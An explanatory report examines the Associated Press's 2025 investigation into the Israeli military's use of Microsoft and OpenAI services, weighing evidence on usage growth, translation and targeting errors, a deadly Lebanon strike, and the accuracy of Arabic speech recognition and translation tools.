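# The Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models (February 2025)

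## What did the Associated Press report, and on what evidence?

On 18 February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of artificial intelligence from Microsoft and OpenAI rose after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, reaching nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls, texts and voice messages, and could then cross-check the results with its own systems for finding targets. AP also heard of mistranslated Arabic and a misread file that could have put the wrong people on target lists. It did not establish that a commercial model had caused a wrongful strike.

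The attack of 7 October killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took more than 250 hostages. Israel set out to eradicate Hamas in Gaza and also fought Hezbollah, an ally of Hamas, in Lebanon. By the time AP published, more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to their health ministries. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had called AI a "game changer" for producing targets faster. Tal Mimran, who served ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that with AI systems the military was approving hundreds a week.

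Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers rent storage, computing power and ready-made software, including tools for transcription and translation. The Israeli military bought access to OpenAI's language models through Azure rather than directly from OpenAI. Azure's customers within the military included Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses communications.

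The military also built its own AI tools. Gospel, launched in early 2021, sorts through digitised intelligence and suggests targets for strikes. Lavender filters intelligence databases and narrows down lists of potential targets, including people. An officer who had used the systems told AP that Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The score draws on information such as family ties (for example, a father who served time as a known militant) and intercepted phone calls. TechCentral.ie, a technology trade site, cited earlier investigative reporting that Lavender initially flagged about 37,000 people.

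### Who talked to the reporters

AP's reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously, the soldiers because they were not authorised to discuss sensitive operations and the employees because they feared retribution. The reporters also reviewed internal company data and documents. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, helps fund AP's coverage of AI and society, and AP states that it alone is responsible for the content.

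The documents and data showed AP how much the military bought, roughly what kinds of service, and which units were named on the subscriptions. AP relied on interviews for its account of how analysts used the services, and for the central part of that account it cited one anonymous intelligence officer who works with the systems. Much of the confusion about this story comes from treating the two kinds of evidence as support for the same claims.

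### From an intercepted call to a cross-check

The process this officer described begins with mass surveillance. The military gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages and uses Azure to compile them. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and machine translation converts the text, mostly from Arabic into Hebrew, so that an analyst can search in minutes more material than anyone could listen to in a year.

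The officer said he used Azure to quickly find terms and patterns in very large amounts of text. For example, he might look for conversations between two people in a 50-page document. Azure could also find passages in which people gave each other directions, which the military could compare with the output of its own AI systems to pinpoint a location. The cross-checking also worked in the other direction. AP did not explain how, but presumably an analyst could take a name or an address from a targeting system and go back to the intercepted material.

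The example of the directions is the closest AP came to linking a commercial product to the choice of a place to strike. The officer's account deserves considerable weight because he was describing his own daily work, and it fits the Microsoft data, in which AP found heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models after 7 October. But AP described no document that traces a call from interception to a target. AP wrote that the data "can" be cross-checked, which describes a capability, and did not report how often analysts used it or how often a strike followed.

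AP also did not name the in-house system used in the cross-check. It may have been Lavender, since intercepted calls feed its scores. Grim and Ahmed (2025), in *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, an article for Drop Site News, wrote that nobody outside knew exactly which companies' technology lay behind Lavender, and that the military had since scaled the program down. The Microsoft data did not identify the particular transcription tools, translation tools or OpenAI models, so AP could not establish whether Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was among them.

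Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former senior safety engineer at OpenAI, told AP that this was "the first confirmation we have gotten" of commercial AI models being used directly in warfare. Her remark was widely repeated. Four weeks earlier, other journalists had published records of the military's purchases of GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models. AP added an insider's account connecting the cloud services to the targeting systems. Khlaaf's description is fair if "directly" means that commercial software handled intelligence which analysts then compared with target data. AP had no evidence for anything stronger, such as a commercial model picking a target by itself.

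### What the documents add

One document set out the terms of a three-year contract, beginning in 2021, between Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense, which buys for the military. The contract was worth $133 million, or about $44 million a year, and made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. It predates the war by two years, so its value doesn't measure the wartime rise in usage. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter version of the AP story that Fortune carried the next day, repeated the usage figures and the officer's account but left out the contract.

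According to the records, Microsoft classed the Israeli military as an "S500" client, a label for its most important customers, who get top priority. The service agreements covered at least 635 subscriptions under the names of divisions, units, bases or project code words, including "8200" and "Mamram", the military's central computing unit. About two weeks after the attack, someone at Glilot, the base that houses Unit 8200, filed an urgent request for Microsoft to put off planned maintenance for the rest of the year because an outage could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". Microsoft's global support team answered about 130 direct requests from the military in the first ten months of the war, and at least nine employees in Israel worked only on the military's account.

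This is good evidence that fighting units depended on Azure in wartime. The maintenance request is especially convincing because whoever wrote it had no reason to exaggerate for a journalist. The evidence about AI is much weaker, since a subscription in Unit 8200's name could cover ordinary storage, and the request does not identify the life-saving systems.

Microsoft declined to comment to AP. About three months later, it publicly acknowledged its deep involvement in the war for the first time, in a blog post that Fortune covered. *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that a review found Israel had used the company's cloud and AI services in the war on Gaza. So at least the existence of the business relationship no longer depends on leaked documents.

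A second large contract came to light in September 2026. Shehadi (2026) reported in *Revealed*, an article for the news site Middle East Eye, that Microsoft had signed a deal worth more than $100 million with the Israeli government in 2024. Middle East Eye found the deal in a list of the defence ministry's purchasing commitments, in a budget report for 2024 that the finance ministry's accountant published in March 2025. The Turkish news site Haksöz Haber, in *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, put the sum at about $125.4 million and said the deal was for software licences.

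Going by its date, the $125 million contract could be a successor to the three-year contract of 2021, but nobody has shown that it is, and Microsoft did not confirm which services it covers. Much of it may be for office software. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the defence ministry has kept its licences for Microsoft Office and Windows, despite pressure from the finance ministry to switch to Google's equivalent. It would therefore be a mistake to add the $125 million to a total for "military AI".

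### How steep was the rise?

Drop Site News, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published usage figures before AP did, in stories on 23 January 2025 based on leaked commercial records from the defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Drop Site News had obtained documents and shared them with the other three. Where the four outlets agree, they are largely relying on the same documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The fullest account of the AI purchases is +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. AP did not say where its own data came from beyond calling it internal company information.

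| What rose | By how much | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services, October 2023 | 7-fold | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| AI services, March 2024 | 64-fold | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| AI services, March 2024 | Nearly 200-fold | Before the week leading up to 7 October | Associated Press |
| GPT-4, from October 2023 | 20-fold | The pre-war period | +972 Magazine |
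| Server use, first two months of the war | Almost two-thirds | The start of the war | Associated Press |
| Data in storage, July 2024 | Doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | Probably the eve of the war | Associated Press |
| Storage use, April 2024 | Over 155% | June 2023 | Grim and Ahmed |
| Average monthly storage use, first six months of the war | 60% | The four months before it | +972 Magazine |

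The two reports probably used different baselines or different periods for their 64-fold and 200-fold increases, though both figures describe March 2024. If the military's use of AI services that month was 64 times its level in September 2023, the month before the war, then a 200-fold increase would require a starting point about a third of the September level.

AP's phrase, "before the week leading up to" the attack, leaves room for that because it does not specify the length of the baseline period, which greatly affects the multiple. Comparing all of March with a single average week of September gives a multiple of about 275 with the same invented numbers. The two reports may also have counted different sets of services. Neither published the absolute quantities behind its multiple, so an outsider cannot resolve the discrepancy. The safest statement is that AI use grew to somewhere between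 dozens of times and a couple of hundred times its earlier level in half a year.

Increases this large also usually mean that use was low at the start, and the army began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, two months before the war. The 20-fold figure alone doesn't show whether use grew from a trial subscription or from routine use across the whole military, which would be very different events.

The storage figures are easier to reconcile. AP's wording leaves unclear whether the doubling by July 2024 was measured from just before the war or from March 2024. Grim and Ahmed found that storage use peaked just before the Rafah offensive of May 2024, which makes a doubling between March and July less likely. If the doubling is measured from just before the war, the three outlets' figures roughly agree, showing that storage grew through the autumn and winter and had more than doubled by the spring.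 AP calculated that the military's 13.6 petabytes of data was about 350 times the amount needed to store every book in the Library of Congress.

The military's reason for turning to outside suppliers is one of the few points attributed to a named officer. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the commander of Mamram, said in a July 2024 lecture that the ground invasion of late October 2023 had overwhelmed the army's own systems, and that the army had decided to "go outside, to the civilian world" for computing power and AI tools. The screen behind her showed the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Google and Amazon hold the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus contract for Israeli government cloud services, which Microsoft bid for and lost. The Azure figures therefore exclude any military use of other clouds.

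### What the military was buying

According to +972 Magazine, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption of Azure AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 made up about a quarter. The military also used a speech-to-text tool and a tool for analysing documents. Grim and Ahmed put the combined share of translation and OpenAI's models at almost 75 percent. This mix supports what AP's officer said. Such heavy use of translation suggests that the military had a lot of foreign-language text to process, and intercepted Arabic is the obvious candidate, although the leaked records do not identify the texts.

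Between October 2023 and June 2024, the defence ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft, or roughly $530 an hour. Further projects worth $30 million were under consideration in 2024. An officer who had worked with Azure staff before the war on a system for monitoring Palestinians told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's developers were so embedded that he thought of them as people already working with the unit.

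About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which are not connected to the internet or public networks. The magazine took this as a sign of operational use, in combat or intelligence, rather than office work. The inference is reasonable, and two sources in Unit 8200 supported it by confirming that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from Azure to gather intelligence. It is still an inference, because the records do not show how the units used the tools or whether GPT-4 ran on any air-gapped system. Microsoft may be unable to provide this information, since it stated that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025).

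The military's public position was hard to reconcile with much of AP's report. In August 2024, a military spokesperson had told +972 Magazine and Local Call that classified information stays on the IDF's segregated networks and does not go to civilian providers, while the officer AP cited described intercepted communications on Azure. Both accounts could be true if the military did not classify the raw intercepts, or if the Azure tools the officer meant ran on isolated hardware, but AP reported neither explanation.

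These usage figures all measure how much of a service the military bought, such as the amount of text translated or the hours of audio transcribed. They don't show what the material was about or what anyone did after reading it. They also cover units with very different jobs. The army's Azure customers included the Ofek Unit, which manages the air force's database of potential targets, and the Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal branch. Usage is therefore a poor measure of how much the services affected targeting, since translating a year's backlog of family phone calls could raise the figures steeply without adding any names to a target list, and one mistranslated sentence could add several names without noticeably changing a monthly total.

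## What errors did Israeli officers describe, and did they lead to strikes?

An Israeli intelligence officer described two specific errors to AP, a mistranslated word and a misread spreadsheet. He caught both, and AP reported no harm from either. He also said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations, but he gave no details, and his remark is the main evidence for the claim that translation errors affected targeting. The one deadly case in the investigation, an airstrike in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother, has no known connection to translation or to a commercial model.

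### The word for "payment"

The officer said the Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is the same as the word for "payment". The translation software once picked the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation missed the error at first. The officer happened to be there and noticed it. He told AP that otherwise, people who were only talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

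An Arabic speaker listening to the whole call would usually know which meaning was intended, because people chasing a late payment also mention sums, dates and shops. Translation software has to choose one Hebrew word, and the Hebrew text doesn't show that the Arabic was ambiguous. An analyst who searches thousands of translated calls for weapons terms will find this one, along with the names and phone numbers of the people on it. Intercepted calls also feed into Lavender's scores. Both are likely routes to a target list, but AP didn't trace what happened to this text.

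People also talk about money far more often than about parts of grenade launchers, so even a low error rate is dangerous. Suppose a hypothetical batch of calls contains 10,000 mentions of payments and 10 of launcher grips, and the software turns 1% of the payment mentions into grips. A search for the weapon part would return 100 innocent mentions and at most 10 relevant ones.

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes a related problem that better translation would not solve. Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the military's software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

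It is unknown whose software made the payment error; AP referred only to "the machine". It could plausibly have been a Microsoft tool, given how much translation the military bought through Azure, but Unit 8200 also had its own tools. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit already used small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. AP also gave no date for the incident, so it may have happened before the wartime surge in Azure use.

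### The rule that an Arabic speaker must check

The military told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation, or other intelligence, that helps identify a target. Mednick and colleagues wrote, more loosely, that a person who knows Arabic "is supposed to" check translations.

In the payment case, someone checked the translation but missed the mistake at first. AP did not report whether the checker was an officer or how good their Arabic was, so it is unclear whether the rule failed or the unit didn't follow it. The checker might have spotted the error on a second look, or someone might have stopped it at a later stage of approval. But the officer said it was caught by chance, so the catch doesn't show that the procedure works.

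The intercepted calls attached to a person's profile come with the time of the call and the names and numbers of the people on it. A reviewer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or even see a translated transcript. A reviewer who reads only the Hebrew will find a fluent sentence about a weapon and have little reason to doubt it, so the review helps with this kind of error only if the reviewer checks the Arabic.

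That takes time, and the officer worried that young colleagues, some under 20, would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly. According to the Washington Post, vetting a target recommended by Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Three minutes is enough to replay one short call, but not a file of them. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature on each strike reveals very little when officers can approve targets in seconds. The payment case supports the narrower claim that a signature shows someone reviewed the material, but not that they heard the call.

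Following the rule also requires enough Arabic speakers. Three people familiar with Unit 8200 told the Washington Post that its leadership had cut Arabic language specialists while reorganising the unit around engineers. One of them said that by 7 October, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice the share of a decade earlier. +972 Magazine reported that commanders in the West Bank could read raw intelligence in Hebrew and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. This shows that machine-translated material was reaching people who could not check it, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, because the military stated the rule to AP in terms of targets and these were arrests, not airstrikes.

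### The exam list

The officer's other example was an Excel spreadsheet in several people's profiles. It was titled "finals" in Arabic and was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza. The system had misidentified the students as potential militants. The officer told AP that the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and that those Palestinians could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake.

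The mistake was to treat the presence of a name on the exam list as evidence against the person. Nothing in this account points to a translation error, and the same mistake could happen even if software translated the title and all thousand names correctly. AP did not explain how the file got into the profiles or why the system treated it as a sign of militancy. The system may have mistaken it for a list of members. The Washington Post reported that being named in Hamas files could raise a person's Lavender score, as could being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. If software misclassified a school's list as a Hamas document, the list would count against everyone named on it.

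It is also unclear whether only the several people whose profiles held the file were at risk, or all of the students on the list.

Requiring a second, independent piece of evidence would have protected most of the students on the exam list, since the military was unlikely to have anything else incriminating them. According to two people who spoke to the Washington Post, the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Nobody has linked the spreadsheet to those lapses, but with less corroboration required, avoiding a mistake depended more on someone opening the file and recognizing it as an exam list.

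AP attributed the error to "the system" without naming it. The system worked on people's profiles, so it was probably one of the military's own targeting systems. The military also bought a document-analysis tool through Azure, so a commercial product could have processed the spreadsheet at some point. No source has said so.

Some retellings describe this near miss as a killing. OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, states that translation and targeting errors "led directly" to the wrongful killing of civilians, and lists high school students among those wrongly targeted. The page labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. AP did not report a strike on the students or link any translation error to a particular death.

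### The strike on the Hijazi-Chour family

On 5 November 2023, Hoda Hijazi was driving away from the fighting on the Lebanese border with her mother, Samira Ayoub, and her daughters Rimas, 14, Taline, 12, and Liane, 10. An Israeli airstrike hit their car near the town of Ainata. Hijazi's uncle Samir Ayoub, a journalist driving in the car ahead, pulled her out alive, but her mother and daughters died. Samir Ayoub told AP reporters that evening that there had been no men in the car (Hatoum and Sewell, 2023, *Local officials say an Israeli airstrike killed a woman and 3 children*).

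The military admitted the strike the same evening. It told the Times of Israel that it had hit "a suspicious vehicle containing several terrorists" and was examining the claim that civilians were inside. Human Rights Watch (2023) found no evidence of a military target nearby and called for an investigation of the attack as an apparent war crime. Its researchers reviewed security camera footage from a shop where the family had stopped shortly before, which they placed about 1.7 kilometres from the strike. The footage shows two women in the front seats and at least two young girls in the back.

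The day after the strike, the military released footage of it with similar videos and photos and a statement that its jets had struck just over 450 Hamas targets. AP identified the strike by matching the road and other features in the footage to satellite images of the place where the girls died. The military had presented the attack as a success a day after saying that it was looking into civilian deaths.

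The family says the shop's video proves that Israeli drones should have seen the women and children. Before setting out, the adults had told the girls to play in front of the house so that the drones would notice them. The video is strong evidence of who was in the car, but it can't show what a drone operator saw or what the people who ordered the strike believed.

An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years. In this case, he said, AI had likely pinpointed a residence, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point the car left, and people in the target room would have decided to strike. Earlier faulty information could have flagged the wrong house, or the military could have hit the wrong vehicle.

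Another soldier who had worked with the targeting systems gave an example of how the first of those errors can arise. AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even though the owner lives elsewhere. The conclusion about who is inside could be wrong even if every record is accurate, which is why, he said, people must confirm who is there before a strike.

The officer's account of the Lebanon strike is weaker evidence than his standing suggests. AP did not report that he took part in it, and his use of "likely" and "could have" suggests he was reasoning from how such strikes usually work. The military's first statement described a suspicious vehicle and did not mention a house. That description fits an error made late in the process, while someone was watching the road, at least as well as it fits a wrong address in a database. A second source, who had knowledge of the strike,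 confirmed in a message seen by AP that it was a mistake but didn't explain what kind.

A military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used during the airstrike itself, but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target or whether it was wrong. The denial is compatible with the officer's account, because he described AI being used at the earlier stage. The military also said that officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome". None of these sources mentioned an intercepted call, a translation or a Microsoft or OpenAI product. There is good evidence that the strike was a mistake, but very little that AI made an error, and no one has shown that a commercial model was involved.

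### The one direct claim about translation and targeting

The officer told AP that he had come across targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. This is the only direct claim in AP's report that translation errors led to targeting errors, and it doesn't specify a product, date or strike. "Targeting mistakes" could mean that bombs hit the wrong people, or that names were wrongly added to a list and later removed. The payment error, which AP gave next as an example, was of the second, less serious kind.

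There are still reasons to believe him. He was describing things he had seen at work, and someone trying to make the military look as bad as possible would not have invented a detailed example in which the error was caught. Two former senior military leaders also told the Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some of the military's AI systems for Arabic failed to understand key slang words and phrases. Bad translations therefore likely got into targeting work, but it is unknown whether any of them led to a strike or whether a commercial model produced them.

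### Why AI's part is hard to isolate

AP's sources said it was extremely hard to identify when AI had enabled an error, because the military uses it alongside so many other forms of intelligence, including human sources. Suppose a mistranslated call raises a man's score, an informant names his street and a drone finds someone at home. If a strike then kills the wrong person, an investigator has to work out whether officers would have chosen the same target without the call. That requires the original audio, the translation, the man's score before and after the call, and a record of what the officers relied on.

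Former officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior military leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew which it was.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. The payment error and the exam list are public because an officer caught them and later talked to a reporter. Officers who acted on a mistranslation that nobody caught would not know there was an error to describe. These two near misses therefore give no basis for estimating how many mistakes got through, or for concluding either that the checks usually work or that undetected errors led to strikes.

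## How reliable are commercial transcription and translation tools on intercepted Arabic?

Commercial tools transcribe standard Arabic well but Palestinian Arabic much less accurately. In a 2026 test, OpenAI's Whisper made about 16 errors per 100 words of standard Arabic and 54 per 100 words of Palestinian speech. The newest services from Microsoft and OpenAI make 20 to 30 errors per 100 words on the neighbouring Syrian and Lebanese dialects. None of the tests used intercepted phone calls, and there appears to be no published error rate for translating spoken Palestinian Arabic into Hebrew. The public evidence therefore can't show how many errors reached Israeli analysts, or how many their reviewers caught.

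### From sound to Hebrew text

A speech recogniser such as Whisper writes a transcript a piece of a word at a time, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. If a voice fades or a truck drives past, the model relies more on what usually comes next in a sentence, so its mistakes tend to read as smoothly as its correct output.

The translation software then works from the transcript alone. Some villagers in the West Bank pronounce *qalb*, the word for heart, much as a city speaker pronounces *kalb*, dog. If the speech recogniser writes "dog", the software translates a correctly spelled Arabic word correctly into Hebrew, and nothing in the result shows the mistake. The software can also mistranslate a perfect transcript when a word has two meanings, like the Arabic word for "payment".

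Some tools add a third step by translating between two other languages through English. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a test of language models on questions in Arabic dialects, used this method to translate dialect into standard Arabic, and its results suggested that mistakes in the English translation caused further mistakes in the next step. Nobody has reported whether the military's Arabic-to-Hebrew tools worked this way.

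### Why phone calls are a hard case

Arabic speakers write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in regional dialects, which have different vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. Some of the largest collections of transcribed speech are mostly in the standard form, according to *NADI 2026*, a report on a yearly research competition (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026). Dialect also has no standard spelling, so two careful transcribers can write the same word differently, and models trained on their transcripts learn from inconsistent examples.

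Even companies that build for dialect face this shortage. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech recogniser that the Dubai company EchoNova made for customer-service calls. Standard Arabic makes up just under half of the training audio for the nine varieties tested, and Lebanese makes up less than 2%.

A phone line also cuts off the higher frequencies that help a listener tell similar consonants apart. Speakers use slang and switch languages mid-sentence. Even a flawless transcript doesn't show that "watermelon" is a code word for a bomb. In a 2021 post, the Israeli military said it also used AI to analyse the emotional tone of communications. The Associated Press noted that experts have found this technique can miss slang, jargon and nuance. The military acknowledged in the same post that wrong decisions in intelligence "may cost lives".

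A customer can repeat a sentence that a voice assistant misunderstood. Someone under surveillance doesn't know that there is a transcript to correct.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can make up text, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School who spoke in a personal capacity, asked AP whether militaries should base these decisions on "things that the model could be making up". AP did not establish that the Israeli military used Whisper, but Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's cloud platform included the model as a built-in offering.

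The main study behind the warning is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of English speech through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text usually changed between runs, so the researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the actual speech, then checked these by hand.

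"Careless Whisper" confirmed that OpenAI's Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested. Those recordings produced 312 faulty transcripts, 38% of which contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names and relationships, or a false claim to authority. In one case, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings.

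The 1.4% is probably an undercount for that material, because the method missed any invented text that came out the same both times. Invented text was also more likely in recordings with longer silences. Intercepted calls have plenty of silence, but the study tested only English, so its rate can't be assumed to apply to Arabic.

It also describes Whisper as it was in spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test that December, after OpenAI had updated the model, only 12 of the 187 recordings still led it to invent text. In January 2024 they tried the same recordings on Microsoft's Azure speech service and three competitors and found no comparable inventions. They had already found none with Google's tools, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so Azure could fail on other recordings and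 still get a perfect score on these.

Later tests found the same problem in other developers' speech recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5%. Whisper remains prone to this. Its large-v3 version, from November 2023, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech in an experiment that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on another set of sounds, which fell to 27.3% after adjustments to the model's internal signals. Pure noise is a harsher test than conversation, and users can remove silent stretches before transcription.

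There is only a rough count of how often Whisper invents text in Arabic. Khaled and colleagues looked for transcripts with more than 50 words and more than five times as many words as the speaker had said. Whisper produced 131 of them from 53,597 Arabic clips, about 0.2%. A single invented sentence would usually be too short to count.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which presents another fix, argues that reviewers can recognise and filter out most text that a model invents during speech. That is plausible for a phrase like "thanks for watching" in a call between cousins, but an analyst searching for talk of violence has much less reason to doubt an invented sentence about a killing.

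### Error rates on Levantine speech

Researchers usually report transcription errors as a word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a human one, count the words that the software replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words in the human transcript. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 20%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

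The measure is somewhat unfair to dialect because it can count a valid alternative spelling as an error. It also gives a wrong verb ending the same weight as a wrong name.

Palestinian Arabic is in the Levantine dialect group, along with Syrian, Lebanese and Jordanian. Three evaluations from 2026 cover the group: *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues), *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues), and one by Khaled and colleagues.

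| Tool | Standard Arabic | Levantine dialect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 15.6% | Palestinian 53.8% | Sullivan and colleagues, *Arab Voices* |
| Best of 14 openly available models | 10.2% | Palestinian 45.6% | Sullivan and colleagues, *Arab Voices* |
| Whisper-large-v3 | – | Four dialects together 53.5% | Ghahroodi and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-transcribe | – | Four dialects together 33.6% | Ghahroodi and colleagues |
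| Whisper-large-v3 | 14.7% | Syrian 39.6%, Lebanese 45.4% | Khaled and colleagues |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 7.6% | Syrian 26.9%, Lebanese 30.4% | Khaled and colleagues |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 7.0% | Syrian 20.0%, Lebanese 23.1% | Khaled and colleagues |

Comparisons between tools are safest within one test because the recordings differ between tests. In Khaled and colleagues' test, Microsoft's new model made about half as many errors as Whisper on the same Syrian and Lebanese clips. Khaled and colleagues work for a vendor that ranked its own product first overall, but they had no motive to flatter Microsoft. The other two tests are also limited, because the Levantine portion of *Arab Voices* lasts less than an hour and the speakers in *Almieyar* were describing pictures, not talking to each other.

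The improvement came after the period that AP investigated. OpenAI released GPT-4o-transcribe in March 2025, a month after AP's report, and MAI-Transcribe-2 is newer. None of the three evaluations includes the speech-to-text tool that Azure offered in 2023 and 2024, whose accuracy matters most here.

Tuning a model on the right dialect also helps a great deal. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025) describes a competition entry that tuned a separate model for each dialect and reduced the error rate on Palestinian speech to 27.4%. An intelligence agency with years of recorded calls could do the same if it had enough Arabic speakers to transcribe them.

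Poor sound pushes error rates back up. For the 2026 competition, Sullivan and colleagues degraded recordings of several dialects to half the sampling rate of an ordinary phone line. Whisper's error rate averaged 81.4%, and the winning entry's averaged 43.2%. The closest thing to a test on real calls is the Iraqi portion of *Arab Voices*, which consists mostly of telephone conversations. The best model there had an error rate of 71.2%, and Whisper had one of 119.9%. Models have also had little Iraqi speech to learn from, so phone audio isn't the only cause of these errors.

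Whisper's word error rate on intercepted Palestinian calls would probably be higher than its measured 54%, although nobody has published that test. An analyst can still tell roughly what a call is about from a transcript with an error for every second word. Such a transcript may be good enough for choosing which calls to listen to, but it is a very poor basis for deciding that a particular person said a particular word.

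### Translation and the military's audit

Translation software has less trouble with written dialect. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested language models on 16 varieties of Arabic, including Palestinian, and found that most of the models could translate dialect into good English. The researchers warn that some models may have seen the test sentences in training. The test also used clean written text, not the output of a speech recogniser.

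Translation is harder when it starts from speech. In the 2026 competition, the best system for translating dialect speech into English scored 20.3 BLEU on Palestinian Arabic. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is not a percentage of correct sentences, and good translations can score well below 100. Jon and colleagues consider translations that score under 10 usually unusable. A score of 20 suggests a rough translation that needs checking.

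English is also the wrong target language for this case, which involves translation into Hebrew. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) tests language models on Arabic and Hebrew words that look related. In one pair, the Arabic word means "reprimand" and the Hebrew word means "help". Such pairs are a good reason not to assume that results for English hold for Hebrew, but the test doesn't measure how often conversations are mistranslated.

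The military's internal audit is more relevant but much less precise. It found that some of the military's Arabic systems missed key slang. Yildirim (2025), in *The Destruction in Gaza*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, says it found inaccuracies in some of the models that translated Arabic communications. No error rate from the audit is public, nor is a list of the products it covered.

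The audit may have been about the military's own software, such as Unit 8200's small language models. Yildirim mentions it just before discussing AP's investigation and writes that AP found OpenAI's models transcribing and translating intercepts, but AP's data did not show which product did which job. We don't know whose models failed, so the audit can't count against Microsoft or OpenAI, but it is good evidence that Arabic slang caused trouble in practice.

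### How much can reviewers repair?

The number of errors that survive the required check by an Arabic speaker depends on the checker's accuracy and the number of calls. Suppose, hypothetically, that software translates 10,000 calls and makes a serious error in 1% of them, or 100 calls. If reviewers see all 100 errors and catch 90%, 10 get through. If they catch 70%, 30 get through. With 100,000 calls, 100 or 300 would get through. Better software may not reduce the total. If it makes half as many errors per call but the military translates ten times as many calls, reviewers have five times as many errors to catch.

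The example assumes that reviewers stay equally careful as their workload grows. There is reason to doubt this, because Tal Mimran, the former legal officer, described hundreds of strike approvals a week. At the old pace of about 20 person-days each, 200 strikes a week would take 4,000 person-days, or nearly 600 people working every day. Unless the military found that many reviewers, each strike must now get far less human time. Some of the time saved may come from software gathering facts that people used to look up, which needn't make the final judgement worse.

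Mimran, who also served on three NATO working groups on new technology in warfare, told AP that relying too much on AI could harden people's existing biases. He said some reviewers might be lazy, while others might be "afraid to go against the machine" and turn out to be wrong. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

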